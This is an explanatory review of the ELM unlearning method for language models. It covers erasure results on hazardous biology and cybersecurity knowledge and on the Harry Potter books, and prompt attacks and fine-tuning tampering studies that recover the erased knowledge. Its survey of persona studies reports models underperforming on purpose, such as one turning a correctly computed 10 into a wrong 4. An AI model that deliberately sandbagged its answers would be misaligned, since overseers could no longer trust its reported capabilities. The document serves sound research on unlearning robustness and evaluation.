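ELM leaves the weights of all layers after the seventh unchanged. If those layers store anything about Harry Potter, it stays there, and ELM can only change the signals that would activate it. A small adapter may still be enough to destroy a fact if the model recalls that fact through the layers the adapter changes. But the adapter's small size is a reason to expect that much of the original network remains intact, including the parts that respond to related subjects.

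### A change of subject as the fluent answer

The paper's appendix on fluency describes the ideal behaviour as that of a model never trained on the concept. It then describes an additional step that makes ELM models acknowledge the concept and suggest another topic.

Gandikota and colleagues take a prompt from the texts about the concept and add a paraphrase of "This is a harmful concept. Let's change the topic to something more fun and ...". The teacher then generates a continuation under the ratio target, using its new words as context to build on rather than as more text about the concept to steer away from. The student receives the whole sequence, including the inserted statement, but only the new words count in the loss. The statement keeps the continuations consistent, because a novice-like continuation of a technical question could otherwise turn to almost any topic.

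The student isn't trained directly to write the statement, but some sample replies from trained models repeat its ideas. When asked about two families of viruses and vaccine development, an ELM model guesses what one family's name means and then writes, "This sounds too dangerous to pursue". Another, when asked about a common human virus, turns to "something more fun and carefree" and continues with computer viruses and video games. Other replies are unrelated to the inserted statement, such as a page of famous quotations with uncertain attributions.

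Calling a topic harmful is different from not knowing it. A model that had never trained on the Harry Potter books might answer a question about Quidditch by guessing what the word means or saying it doesn't recognise it, but it would have no reason to think the topic was dangerous. A model that changes the subject when Quidditch comes up, but not when football does, must be able to tell the two apart, so some information about the concept is still affecting its output.

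That information may be slight. The model could have lost every rule of Quidditch and still treat the name as a word to avoid. A change of subject therefore doesn't prove that the knowledge remains, but like a fixed refusal, it isn't evidence of ignorance either. Gandikota and colleagues measure seamlessness by fluency, which doesn't distinguish a fluent change of subject from a fluent wrong guess.

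A developer may reasonably prefer this behaviour, because confident inventions like those of the Who's Harry Potter model could do harm if the subject were dangerous. Gandikota and colleagues add that developers can configure the behaviour by changing the prompt, so it is an optional part of ELM. They also found that two larger models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3-70B, don't need the fluency loss. For models of that size, a developer could drop the inserted statement and see what the ratio target produces by itself.

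### Is the classifier introspective?

Gandikota and colleagues justify calling ELM's classifier introspective by claiming that a language model can evaluate whether a text demonstrates knowledge of a concept, and that the method uses the model's ability to evaluate its own knowledge. The ratio gives some support to the first claim but very little to the second.

ELM compares how well a passage fits two descriptions of a writer, one expert and one novice. It doesn't test what the model knows or check whether the passage contains a fact. The descriptions affect style as well as content. An expert prefix makes technical terms and a confident tone more likely, while a novice prefix favours slang, hedging and remarks about being new to the subject. The sentence "umm I think the owl's called Hedwig??" contains the correct name but could still score as a novice's.

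Sample replies suggest that the student learns the novice role along with the ignorance. A reply about the common human virus includes a question about whether "the novice writer" really doesn't know about a certain connection, and one about a computer security tool includes the phrase "very early days for me when it comes to coding". Missing knowledge alone would not explain a mention of novice writers, but text that follows a novice prefix might well include one. These few selected examples do not show how often this happens.

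The ratio can also make elementary facts more likely, because introductions for beginners state them while experts writing for one another leave them out. After "Harry Potter is a", a novice prefix might give "wizard" a probability of 0.6 and an expert prefix only 0.3, because the expert is more likely to write about publishing or literary tradition. The ratio is then 2, and the formula raises the probability of the correct answer. If neither prefix changes a prediction, every ratio is 1, and the target keeps the model's original prediction for any value of η, even when that prediction contains the knowledge to be removed.

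One clear advantage of self-reference over an outside classifier is that it follows the associations of the particular model being trained. If Zephyr-7B wrongly connected the name "Hermes" with Harry's owl, the expert prefix would probably raise the probability of "Hermes", and the target would lower it. A list of true facts about the series would not include this error. The ratio therefore draws on the model's own knowledge, but only to the extent that this knowledge appears in what the model would write as an expert and not as a novice.

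One could test the stronger claim by comparing the ratio on correct, equally technical answers to questions the model can and can't answer. If the ratio responded mainly to style, it would be similar for both groups. The result would depend largely on the novice prefix, since ELM can pick out a known fact only if that prefix makes the model less likely to state it.

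## Erasure of Language Memory: what the tests found

Gandikota and colleagues used ELM to erase the WMDP subjects of biology and computer security from six language models, and the Harry Potter books from a seventh. Afterward, the models did little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions about the WMDP subjects, and they kept most of their general knowledge. However, two later studies recovered most or all of the erased knowledge by training ELM models a little further.

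### Multiple-choice scores

The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after erasure. Guessing would score 25%. The figures for the two largest models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3-70B, come from versions trained without the fluency loss.

| Model | Biology | Computer security | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 64.4 → 29.7 | 44.3 → 27.2 | 58.5 → 56.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.6 → 28.7 | 44.3 → 26.4 | 59.7 → 55.4 |
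| Llama-3-8B | 71.2 → 33.3 | 45.3 → 26.6 | 62.1 → 57.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 71.3 → 32.2 | 46.7 → 27.2 | 63.7 → 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7 → 32.7 | 61.8 → 27.5 | 80.8 → 78.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 82.4 → 32.1 | 54.8 → 28.0 | 77.7 → 75.7 |

In biology, ELM removed 88% of Zephyr-7B's lead over guessing and lowered its MMLU score by 1.9 points. Zephyr's score on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4o grades long answers to general questions out of 10, fell only slightly, from 7.3 to 7.1. Llama-3-8B's scores fell further, by 4.9 points on MMLU and from 5.6 to 4.8 on MT-Bench.

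RMU, the method that pushes activations in a random direction, did about as well as ELM on Zephyr-7B, with 30.5% in biology and 57.5% on MMLU. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ELM appeared far ahead, with 32.2% in biology against RMU's 46.2%. But Gandikota and colleagues used the RMU developers' released model for Zephyr, while for Llama they had to find suitable RMU settings themselves. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) later applied both methods to the same Llama model with other settings in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. RMU then scored 26% in biology and ELM 24%, and each lowered MMLU from 64% to 59%. ELM's earlier lead on Llama was therefore probably due to poor settings for RMU.

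Erasure in Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3-70B did not use the fluency loss, which trains smaller models to change the subject, so that training cannot explain the larger models' low scores. Adding the fluency loss made little difference, with biology scores of 33.1% and 33.7%. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that larger models stay fluent without it because they have more precise internal classifiers. Larger models might also be less disrupted by an unusual training target, and the experiments do not separate these explanations.

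Every model stayed a little above 25%, the score expected from random guessing. Some knowledge may have survived, but a person who has never studied biology can also score above 25% by ruling out implausible options. Comparison with a model trained without the WMDP material would show how much of the margin comes from such elimination, but the study had no such model.

To test erasure of the Harry Potter books, Gandikota and colleagues used Llama-2-7B Chat and expanded Lynch and colleagues' two-option questions to four options. ELM lowered accuracy from 66.4% to 38.3%, while the published Who's Harry Potter model scored 58.6% and RMU 51.0%. Guessing would score 25%, so ELM removed about two thirds of the model's lead over guessing, and Who's Harry Potter removed about a fifth. ELM also did the least damage to general knowledge, lowering MMLU from 47.0% to 45.3%. The comparison with RMU is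 weak, since the researchers say a more thorough search might have found better settings for it.

The model still scores 13 points above guessing, a wider margin than in biology. ELM's training used only extracts from the novels, whereas the original model was presumably also trained on encyclopaedia articles and fan sites about them. Knowledge from those sources may have been harder to erase.

### What each loss contributes

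Gandikota and colleagues removed or replaced one part of ELM at a time on Zephyr-7B. Some versions used a random vector instead of the ratio target in the erase loss, and others used random Wikipedia text instead of the text in the fluency loss. The last column is their measure of fluency, on which lower scores are supposed to be better.

| Version | Biology | Computer security | MMLU | MT-Bench | Reverse perplexity |
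|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 7.1 | 11.0 |
| No erase loss | 64.8 | 42.7 | 58.0 | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| No retain loss | 24.3 | 25.8 | 23.6 | 1.2 | 22.0 |
| No fluency loss | 27.6 | 26.4 | 55.7 | 6.6 | 29.8 |
| Random erase target | 57.9 | 28.7 | 57.8 | 7.0 | 10.9 |
| Random fluency text | 29.8 | 30.0 | 56.6 | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| Both random | 51.3 | 30.6 | 58.4 | 6.7 | 9.5 |

Without the retain loss, the model's WMDP biology score came closest to the 25% expected from chance, but the model also scored at chance on MMLU and got 1.2 out of 10 on MT-Bench. A model that has lost its general abilities would also score about 25% on WMDP, so a low score is little evidence of targeted erasure unless the model still performs well on other tests.

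The fluency loss works slightly against erasure. Removing it lowered the biology score by about 2 points on Zephyr-7B. In a separate experiment on Llama-3-8B, the score was 28% without the fluency loss and 37% with it at its standard weight.

With a random erase target, the biology score stayed at 57.9%, so the large drop under full ELM depends on the ratio target built from the novice and expert prompts. In computer security, the random target lowered the score to 28.7%, only 1.5 points above full ELM, so near-chance accuracy in that subject is poor evidence that the two prompts specify ignorance especially well. None of these versions trained a student on the novice prompt alone, so they don't show what the expert prompt adds.

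The small adapters also protect general knowledge. When Gandikota and colleagues trained the full weights of the chosen layers instead, biology fell to 25.4%, but MMLU fell to 45.2% and MT-Bench to 3.4.

### Traces inside the network

Gandikota and colleagues also used linear probes to look for the answers in Zephyr-7B's activations. After ELM or RMU, the probes did little better than guessing at any layer, in both subjects. After Representation Noising (RepNoise), which trains a model's activations on harmful text to resemble random noise, the probes still found some answers in computer security.

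The researchers also measured activation norms, which are the lengths of the activation vectors at each layer and show how large the activations are overall. On texts about the erased subjects, both ELM and RMU pushed the norms outside their normal range in the early layers. The norms returned to normal in the middle layers after ELM but stayed abnormal through the rest of the network after RMU. Gandikota and colleagues think that ELM alters how the model retrieves knowledge but leaves the later work of predicting text intact, and that RMU's disturbance of the late layers may be why the model becomes less fluent.

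A typical activation norm shows only that the activations have their usual overall size, and their content could still be unusual. The early disturbance is also unlike real ignorance, because there is no obvious reason why a model never trained on biology would process biology texts abnormally. The disturbance suggests that the erased model still detects the subject and responds to it differently.

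Changing the adapted layers may have destroyed the facts, or the adapters may only block access to facts that later layers still store. A probe would find nothing in the second case either, because no answer would form in the activations. Accuracy fell suddenly about halfway through training, then slowly. This looks more like the failure of a shared step in recall than the loss of separate facts, but an average score can't show which happened.

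### Reverse perplexity

To measure fluency, Gandikota and colleagues gave each model WMDP questions and let it write up to 500 tokens in reply. A second model, Llama-3.1-8B, then processed the reply and assigned a probability pᵢ to each token. The score, called reverse perplexity, is

exp( −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ )

where N is the number of tokens. If every token had a probability of one sixth, the score would be 6. A lower score means that the second model found the text easier to predict.

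Predictable text isn't always good. Suppose a reply begins with ten surprising tokens, each with a probability of 0.01, and then repeats them until it reaches 500 tokens. Because the text repeats, the second model might give each of the other 490 tokens a probability of 0.99. The reverse perplexity is then 1.1, close to the best possible score of 1.

Something like this seems to have happened in the ablations. The version with both random replacements scored better than full ELM, 9.5 against 11.0, but the sample reply Gandikota and colleagues print for it is the non-word "crefactor" repeated with rising numbers. The version without the erase loss scored 2.7, less than half the original model's 6.0, while its biology accuracy stayed at the original level. Training on the fluency text evidently makes replies much more predictable whether or not the model forgets anything.

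The scores for the main models show a similar problem.

| Model | Original | RMU | RepNoise | ELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 6.0 | 24.8 | 25.0 | 10.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.5 | 29.9 | 26.7 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.1 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 7.4 |

On Llama-3-8B, all three erasure methods score better than the original model. RMU scores best, although it cut MMLU accuracy from 62.1% to 40.1% and the MT-Bench score from 5.6 to 3.9. A model this damaged is unlikely to write better than the original. Repetitive or very simple replies would explain the result, but the scores alone can't confirm this.

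Gandikota and colleagues say that ELM produces more fluent text about erased subjects than RMU and RepNoise do. Their figures support this for Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B, but RMU scores slightly better on Llama-3-8B, and ELM scores worst of the three on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The comparison on the Llama models is also uneven because RMU and RepNoise erased much less there, and a model that retains the knowledge can give a fluent, correct reply.

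Reverse perplexity can also penalise replies that convincingly imitate a novice. Llama-3.1-8B was presumably trained on a good deal of biology, so it can predict a textbook explanation more easily than a layperson's wrong guess. Some of the increase from 6.0 to 10.9 on Zephyr-7B may therefore come from missing knowledge rather than poor writing. The score also doesn't measure whether a reply is relevant to the question.

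On the larger models, which needed no fluency loss term, ELM raised reverse perplexity from 2.8 to 4.3 for Llama-3-70B and from 3.2 to 5.1 for Qwen2.5-32B. These modest increases fit the researchers' claim that large models stay fluent. On the Harry Potter model, ELM and Who's Harry Potter both scored 3.4, slightly better than the original model's 3.6.

### What the erased models write

Few of the paper's sample replies read like answers from someone who has never learned the subject. The closest, about two families of viruses, suggests that alphaviruses might be "alpha dominant" and then describes the topic as too dangerous.

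Most of the other samples ramble. The response to one exam-style question about recurring infections is a first-person monologue about living with herpes, which moves on to twelve-step groups and personal debt. Another question produces a request for a topic that is "fun, exciting, non-sciencey".

The reply that mentions "the novice writer" also includes a complaint that "he again redirects" to television and video games. These phrases seem to be comments on the two parts of the training, the novice role and the change of subject. The reply's claim that a human virus has turned into a kind of computer virus is uninformed, but a person would be unlikely to make that mistake.

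Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that the text sometimes lacks coherent meaning and suggest that their change to the probabilities may be too aggressive, which is plausible for a target with an exponent of 500. MT-Bench does not measure how common this is, because its questions are not about the erased subjects.

On unrelated questions, the erased model's sample replies are close to the original model's. Its chocolate cake recipe adds a cup of chocolate chips, and its advice on teaching a biology class starts with the same sentences. The reply about the moons of Mars gives Phobos's distance from the planet's surface first as 9,376 miles and then as 3,700 miles. The original model had correctly given almost the same number as the first, but in kilometres. One sample isn't enough to show that erasure caused the error.

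### Damage to neighbouring subjects

An erasure method should be able to remove knowledge of Harry Potter without removing knowledge of other fantasy novels. Gandikota and colleagues tested Zephyr-7B on the MMLU subjects closest to biology and computer security and found that ELM and RMU both caused small losses, with ELM causing less. They list damage to related concepts as a limitation.

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues found much larger losses in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025). They erased 11 concepts, including Harry Potter, golf and uranium, from the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They then asked the models open-ended questions about each concept and about similar subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* after erasing Harry Potter, and had another AI model mark the answers. The table gives ELM's scores as a percentage of the original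 model's.

| Test | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Erased concept | 15.0 | 21.2 |
| Similar subjects | 53.9 | 71.1 |
| MMLU | 89.3 | 98.2 |
| Ordinary writing tasks | 99.3 | 98.0 |

With ELM, Gemma lost nearly half of its accuracy on similar subjects and Llama lost more than a quarter. With RMU, Gemma kept 77.2% of its accuracy and Llama kept 86.7%. The writing tasks were everyday requests, such as giving three steps for staying healthy, so the near-perfect scores show that ELM left general writing ability intact. Like MT-Bench, these tasks don't test replies about the erased concept.

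Several differences in set-up could explain the greater damage. Gandikota and colleagues trained on thousands of texts per subject, while Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a single Wikipedia article per concept and trained on it for between 40 and 440 passes. They also used exponents of 1,000 to 5,000, at least twice the original 500. Training repeatedly on one article with a stronger target could easily extend the erasure to related material. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried about 100 combinations of settings for each method and kept the one with the best balance between erasure, preserved knowledge and coherence, so they gave ELM a fair test under these conditions.

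A model that has lost all its knowledge of a neighbouring subject can still get a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing, but almost no open questions. The small losses that Gandikota and colleagues found on MMLU, which uses four-option questions, may therefore understate the damage.

### Recognising an answer and writing one

Gur-Arieh and colleagues developed a competing method called PISCES, which finds the directions in a model's feed-forward layers that represent a concept and removes them. In their tests, PISCES erased slightly more than ELM on Gemma, leaving 14.3% of the original accuracy, and clearly more on Llama, leaving 7.7%. But these figures come from open-ended questions, and a model may be unable to write an answer that it can still pick from a list.

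*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) tested several erasure methods on both open and multiple-choice questions. On eight concepts, PISCES cut Gemma's accuracy on open questions from 62.0% to 6.5%. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, accuracy fell only from 74.2% to 60.5%. The paper did not test ELM, but PISCES's advantage over ELM might shrink or reverse on a multiple-choice test.

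Suslik and colleagues also found that results depend on the question format used to choose a method's settings. The CRISP method lowered Gemma's multiple-choice accuracy to 28.7% when they chose its settings on multiple-choice questions, but only to 58.5% when they chose them on open questions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose ELM's settings on open questions, so their ELM models may still have recognised many answers that they no longer wrote. The WMDP results are stronger evidence of erasure because ELM brought models close to chance on multiple-choice questions, the harder format.

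### Bringing the knowledge back

Gandikota and colleagues first tried to extract the erased knowledge without changing the weights. They ran automated searches for text that, when added to a question, would make a model answer it. The main search succeeded on the original models within 200 steps but failed on ELM models even after 5,000. A second type of search also failed.

Che and colleagues, whose co-authors include Gandikota, had more success. Their best change to the prompt raised ELM's biology score from 24% to 38%. Their test only required the model to pick the right option from a list, whereas Gandikota and colleagues tried to get it to write an answer. Better prompting alone may account for some of the gain, since the original model also improved, from 70% to 75%. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) also found ELM vulnerable to changes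 in the prompt, and concluded that ELM suppresses knowledge in the output without removing it internally.

The three studies also tested whether further training restores the knowledge. Their set-ups differed considerably.

| | Gandikota and colleagues | Che and colleagues | Gur-Arieh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B |
| Text used for erasure | 5,000 biology and 1,000 computer security texts | 1,600 biology texts | One Wikipedia article per concept |
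| Attempts to restore knowledge | One type of training, on the erasure texts | Several types of tampering, best result reported | Training on related text without the test answers |
| Score after erasure | Biology 29.7%, computer security 27.2% | Biology 24% | 15% and 21% of original accuracy |
| Score after the attempt | Biology 42.2%, computer security 29.4% | Biology 71% | 85% and 103% of original accuracy |

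In Gandikota and colleagues' test, retraining recovered 36% of the accuracy lost in biology and 13% of that lost in computer security. They conclude that retraining can restore the knowledge, but with difficulty. The study had no comparison model that had never been trained on this knowledge, so the 12.5-point gain in biology could be new learning, recovered knowledge or both. The small gain in computer security doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed, because the researchers don't report how long they trained and a longer run might have recovered more.

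After the most effective form of tampering that Che and colleagues tried, the ELM model scored 71% in biology, as high as the original model under the same kind of attack. This was the fullest recovery among the eight erasure methods they tested. Their training runs used at most 400 short texts and 50 steps. The texts contained at most about 205,000 tokens, roughly as much as two novels. That seems too little to teach a model that much biology from scratch, so the knowledge was much more likely still in the weights.

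The ELM models that Che and colleagues trained differed from the originals in more than the base model. They used adapters of rank 64 instead of 4, and general Wikipedia text for the retain loss instead of texts on safe but related subjects. Any of these changes might have made the erasure easier to reverse. But Che and colleagues also looked for the worst case among many attempts, while Gandikota and colleagues reported only one attempt, and this difference alone would tend to make the first group's figure higher. Gandikota worked on both studies, so it is less likely that Che and colleagues simply implemented ELM badly.

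Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed their test to limit how much of the recovery could come from new learning. They collected Wikipedia articles and AI-written text about each concept, and removed sentences that might contain answers to the test questions. After erasure with ELM, training on the remaining text still restored accuracy to 85% of its original level on Gemma and 103% on Llama. The margins of error are wide, at 14 and 10 points, and the filter may have missed some answers. Even so, a model that had lost the facts should not regain nearly all of them from text that leaves them out. Models erased with PISCES recovered less, reaching 52% and 65%.

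These results favour the second explanation of the probe findings, that ELM blocks access to facts the weights still store. Similarly, probes found little in Kaleem's small models after RMU, but the facts returned quickly. But the recovery tests used different models from the probe study, so the Zephyr-7B adapters could have destroyed more than the others did.

Part of the knowledge that survives erasure may be in the token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it enters the network. Suslik and colleagues used RMU to erase concepts from a Llama model, which lowered its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about them from 84% to 23%. Further training raised accuracy to 70%, but only to 47% when they had also removed the concept from the embeddings of related tokens, such as "Hogwarts". When they combined this embedding edit with another method, which edits the feed-forward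 layers directly, accuracy after retraining reached only 35%. ELM may have the same weakness because its adapters leave the embeddings unchanged.

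## Can a prompted model behave as if it did not know?

ELM's novice prompt and the simpler instructions of later methods are based on the assumption that a model told to be ignorant will predict what an ignorant person would write. Most of the evidence for or against this comes from outside unlearning. Researchers who use language models to play school pupils, survey respondents or story characters need the models to stay within what those people know, and have measured how often the models fail to do so. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) calls this failure competence leakage, meaning knowledge or reasoning that doesn't fit the person the model is supposed to be.

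These findings apply only partly to unlearning. Many of the studies test skills such as reading or arithmetic, whereas erasing Harry Potter concerns stored facts. They also look at finished answers, while distillation trains the student on the teacher's probability for every token. Leakage is therefore more serious for unlearning, because a prompted model that slightly favours the right answer may never state it, but the preference still enters the training target.

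### Three effects that look alike

Prompting a model to act ignorant can make it answer as if it lacked the knowledge. It can also lead the model to use its knowledge to avoid the right answer, or to change only its manner of answering. The replies in this table are invented.

| Effect of the prompt | Reply about the name of Harry's owl | Accuracy on four-option questions |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | "No idea. Max, maybe?" | About 25% |
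| Wrong answers on purpose | "It's Max." | Can fall well below 25% |
| A novice's tone | "umm, Hedwig I think??" | Close to the original model's |

A model that scores far below 25% over many questions must be able to recognise the right answers, because it avoids them.

In *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025) told models to solve school maths problems as a weak pupil who makes careless errors, lacks confidence and counts on their fingers. Another model rated how much this reasoning differed from the model's reasoning as a strong pupil, from 1 (no contrast) to 3 (strong contrast). OpenAI's o1 scored 2.7, so it sounded quite different in the two roles, but it solved 99% of the problems in both. It often made a mistake, noticed it and corrected it.

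Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its accuracy from 99% to 74%. When the researchers asked it to check whether its answers suited the role and revise them, accuracy fell to 27%. Asking the model to review its answers can't remove its ability to add, so the extra errors were almost certainly deliberate.

These models date from 2024, but a newer one did something similar. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) asked models for the reasoning that might lead a pupil to a particular wrong answer. In one problem, the right answer was 10 and the pupil had written 4. Claude Sonnet 4 set up the equation x + 2 = 12, correctly found x = 10, and then added a step to turn the 10 into a 4.

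Training can also teach a model wrong answers instead of ignorance. Song, Guo and Lin (2026), in *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, wanted an artificial pupil for human students to teach, and chose unlearning because they thought a novice prompt would leave the model's competence in place. Their training target replaced each correct answer about the programming language Python with three plausible wrong ones. At the higher settings, accuracy fell from about 85% to below 50%. One of the resulting models explained that a piece of syntax hides error messages for security reasons, which is a confident misconception rather than a gap in knowledge. They say in the abstract that unlearning gave more novice-like replies than prompting, but they list the comparison with prompting as future work.

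### A reading test with real pupils

*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compared models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6. The pupils gave about 72,000 answers to 750 questions on 156 short texts. The researchers split the school classes into two halves, one to compare with the models and one to show how much two groups of real pupils differ. For each pupil in the first half, a model answered the same questions. The prompt told it to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old who "may not always answer correctly".

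The pupils in the first half answered 68.7% of the questions correctly on average, and those in the second half 66.1%. The six models scored between 95.6% and 98.5%. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored highest, above the less capable Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so greater ability didn't help a model hold back. Writing the whole prompt in Norwegian hardly changed the scores of the two models tested that way.

An average can hide differences in spread, so Balog and Bakken also compared the distributions of individual scores. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

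JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = ½(P + Q)

P is the share of real pupils at each score, Q is the share of simulated pupils at each score, and M is the average of the two. Comparing each distribution with M avoids dividing by zero when one group has nobody at some score. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For example, if half the real pupils score high and half score low, while every simulated pupil scores high, the divergence is 0.31.

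The two halves of the real pupils differed by only 0.006. The models' divergences from the real pupils ranged from 0.634 to 0.773, while random guessing was closer, at 0.518. Guessing gave an average score of 0.378, but its scores were spread out, while the models' scores bunched near the top.

Balog and Bakken tried to lower two models' scores by telling them to answer as below-average readers who get about two questions in three right. The instruction had almost no effect on Llama-3.3-70B, but Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored within 0.073 of the pupils' average.

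They also changed correct answers to wrong ones at random until the average score matched that of real pupils. For Llama, this meant changing about 29% of its correct answers. But the simulated pupils tended to get different questions wrong from real pupils. The rank correlation in question difficulty between the two groups was 0.065, compared with 0.845 between two halves of the real pupils. Similarly, a score near 25% on WMDP is weak evidence of ignorance because it doesn't show whether the errors are ones an uninformed person would make.

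Limiting the information available to the model worked better. In the most successful version, the model read the text, noted at most four facts, and then answered each question from these notes alone. Llama's gap from the pupils' average shrank from 0.279 to 0.037, and the divergence from 0.679 to 0.093. When the model saw the question before taking notes, the gap was still 0.238, presumably because the notes usually contained the answer. Keeping four random facts from a list of twelve worked about as well as keeping the four most important. Even in the most successful version, the model's mistakes were not very similar to the pupils', since the rank correlation with the pupils' difficulties was only 0.297.

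A developer can remove a text from a model's input, but a novice prompt can't remove facts about Harry Potter, because they are stored in the weights. The test also measures how well a model imitates limited reading skill when the text is in its input, so it can't show how much stored knowledge still affects a model's answers when it is told to act as if it lacked that knowledge.

### Rating things the persona has never heard of

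*Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether models can ignore stored knowledge. Five models from OpenAI and Google played survey respondents and rated obscure products, companies and organisations from 1 to 7. In the main condition, the prompt stated that the respondent had never heard of the item.

Ratings have no correct answer, so a rating alone can't show that the persona is using knowledge it is supposed to lack. Asking the persona whether it knows the item doesn't help either, because the reply comes from the same role-play. Lee and colleagues therefore paired each real item with an invented one that had a similar name. For example, they paired psyllium husk, a fibre supplement, with "Psyllyer humb". Both names suggest the same sort of product, but the model should have no facts about the invented one. Subtracting one rating from the other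 should remove the effect of a persona's tendency to give high ratings or to trust anything that sounds like a supplement, since that tendency should affect both ratings. To exclude names a model might know, the researchers generated 1,158 candidates and discarded the 697 that at least one of the models claimed to recognise.

In a separate check, two models each answered 96 questions about whether the persona knew a real item, and neither ever answered yes. However, across 88 items with a good record, the five models rated the real item 0.324 points above its twin on average (95% interval 0.243 to 0.407). The gap appeared in all five models and for 72 of the 88 items. Under an expert persona, ratings of good and bad items differed by at least 2.8 points, so the instruction suppressed much of the models' knowledge. But if the twins are fair matches, a truly ignorant respondent should show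 no gap.

For items with a bad record, the average gap was 0.077, with an interval that included zero. This average combined two opposite effects. On direct questions about a documented hazard, the models rated the real item 0.359 points below its twin, but on less direct questions about a company or organisation, such as how likely the respondent was to buy from it, they rated the real one 0.438 points higher.

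Lee and colleagues explain this by separating familiarity from content. A real name may seem more trustworthy whatever its record, while the facts should raise ratings of good items and lower ratings of bad ones. If d₊ is the gap for good items and d₋ the gap for bad ones, the two parts are

F = (d₊ + d₋) / 2 and S = (d₊ − d₋) / 2

where F is the effect of familiarity and S the effect of the facts. For household chemicals, d₊ was 0.285 and d₋ was −0.565, which gives F = −0.140 and S = 0.425. For brands the gaps were 0.505 and 0.631, so F = 0.568 and S = −0.063. The facts seem to have leaked into the ratings of chemicals, and mainly a sense that the company exists into those of brands. The calculation assumes that good and bad facts have equally strong effects, and the researchers chose the grouping after seeing the averages.

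The twins are a good but imperfect control. A person who has never heard of psyllium husk still knows what a husk is, and might reasonably prefer it to a humb. Part of the gap may therefore come from the wording, and Lee and colleagues could not measure how much without human respondents. Their result is still a clear reason not to accept a teacher's denial as proof of ignorance, because the instruction that produced perfect denials did not produce matching ratings.

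### Forgetting everything after a date

An instruction to forget all events after a certain date is closer to the prompts used for unlearning. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that such prompts worked on about 82.5% of direct factual questions, but on only 19.2% of questions where a later event affected the answer without being mentioned in the question. For example, a model told to forget everything after 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics to take place in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 came after the cutoff.

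A prompt to act ignorant of Harry Potter could fail in the same way. The teacher might deny knowing what Hogwarts is but still explain why tourists at King's Cross station queue to be photographed with a luggage trolley. If the erasure student were trained only on questions that name the books, its training would not cover the trolley question. If the developer added that question, the teacher might supply the answer.

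*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) checked that such failures weren't due to confusion about dates. The study used only historical events that Llama-3.3-70B could date correctly, set the cutoff at or before each event, and asked the model whether the event had ever occurred. The model correctly answered no 72% of the time, and 89.5% of the time when it first had to restate its cutoff and then recall relevant facts from before it. A developer can therefore get a teacher to reveal less of what it is supposed not to know by improving the prompt.

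The size of the leak on indirect questions is uncertain. With the same basic prompt and measure, GPT-4o succeeded on 14% of them in Gao and colleagues' test and 57% in Asai and colleagues' test. The second test used only questions that every model could answer normally. The effect of reasoning is also unclear. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step lowered its success on a stricter measure from 50.5% to 25.1%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up later events. But Gao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, succeeded on about 70% of indirect questions, compared with about 14% for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before answering. A reasoning model may do well by recalling that the Games moved to 2021 and working out what someone in 2018 would have said. That would give the right target for a student, even though the model would be using its knowledge of the move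 to produce it.

### Why knowledge gets through

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe a model trained only to predict text as a mixture of many possible authors:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here c is the text so far, u is what comes next, and z is the author's state, including beliefs and goals. On this view, a novice prompt works mainly by making ignorant authors more likely. Suppose an author who knows the books would name Hedwig with probability 0.95, and an author who doesn't would name her with probability 0.05. If the prompt leaves the two equally likely, the model predicts "Hedwig" with probability 0.50. Some weight on informed authors is reasonable, because people who know a subject well often write the lines of characters who don't, as in novels and textbook dialogues.

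Kang and colleagues use the word "nescience" for the problem of not knowing. They say that both text-prediction models and models trained to follow instructions struggle to "unknow" things. Text-prediction models reproduce common misconceptions, but usually less often than people do. The researchers suggest adding a second model that estimates how likely a given person is to know a fact and sometimes makes the first model answer again without that fact. These remarks come from a discussion section and are not supported by an experiment.

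A model might also leak because it overestimates what novices know. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) used 630 remarks that ten students made while solving chemistry problems. On average, GPT-4.1 estimated a 69% chance that the student would get the next step right, but the students succeeded about 36% of the time. With more information about the problem, its estimates rose to 83%.

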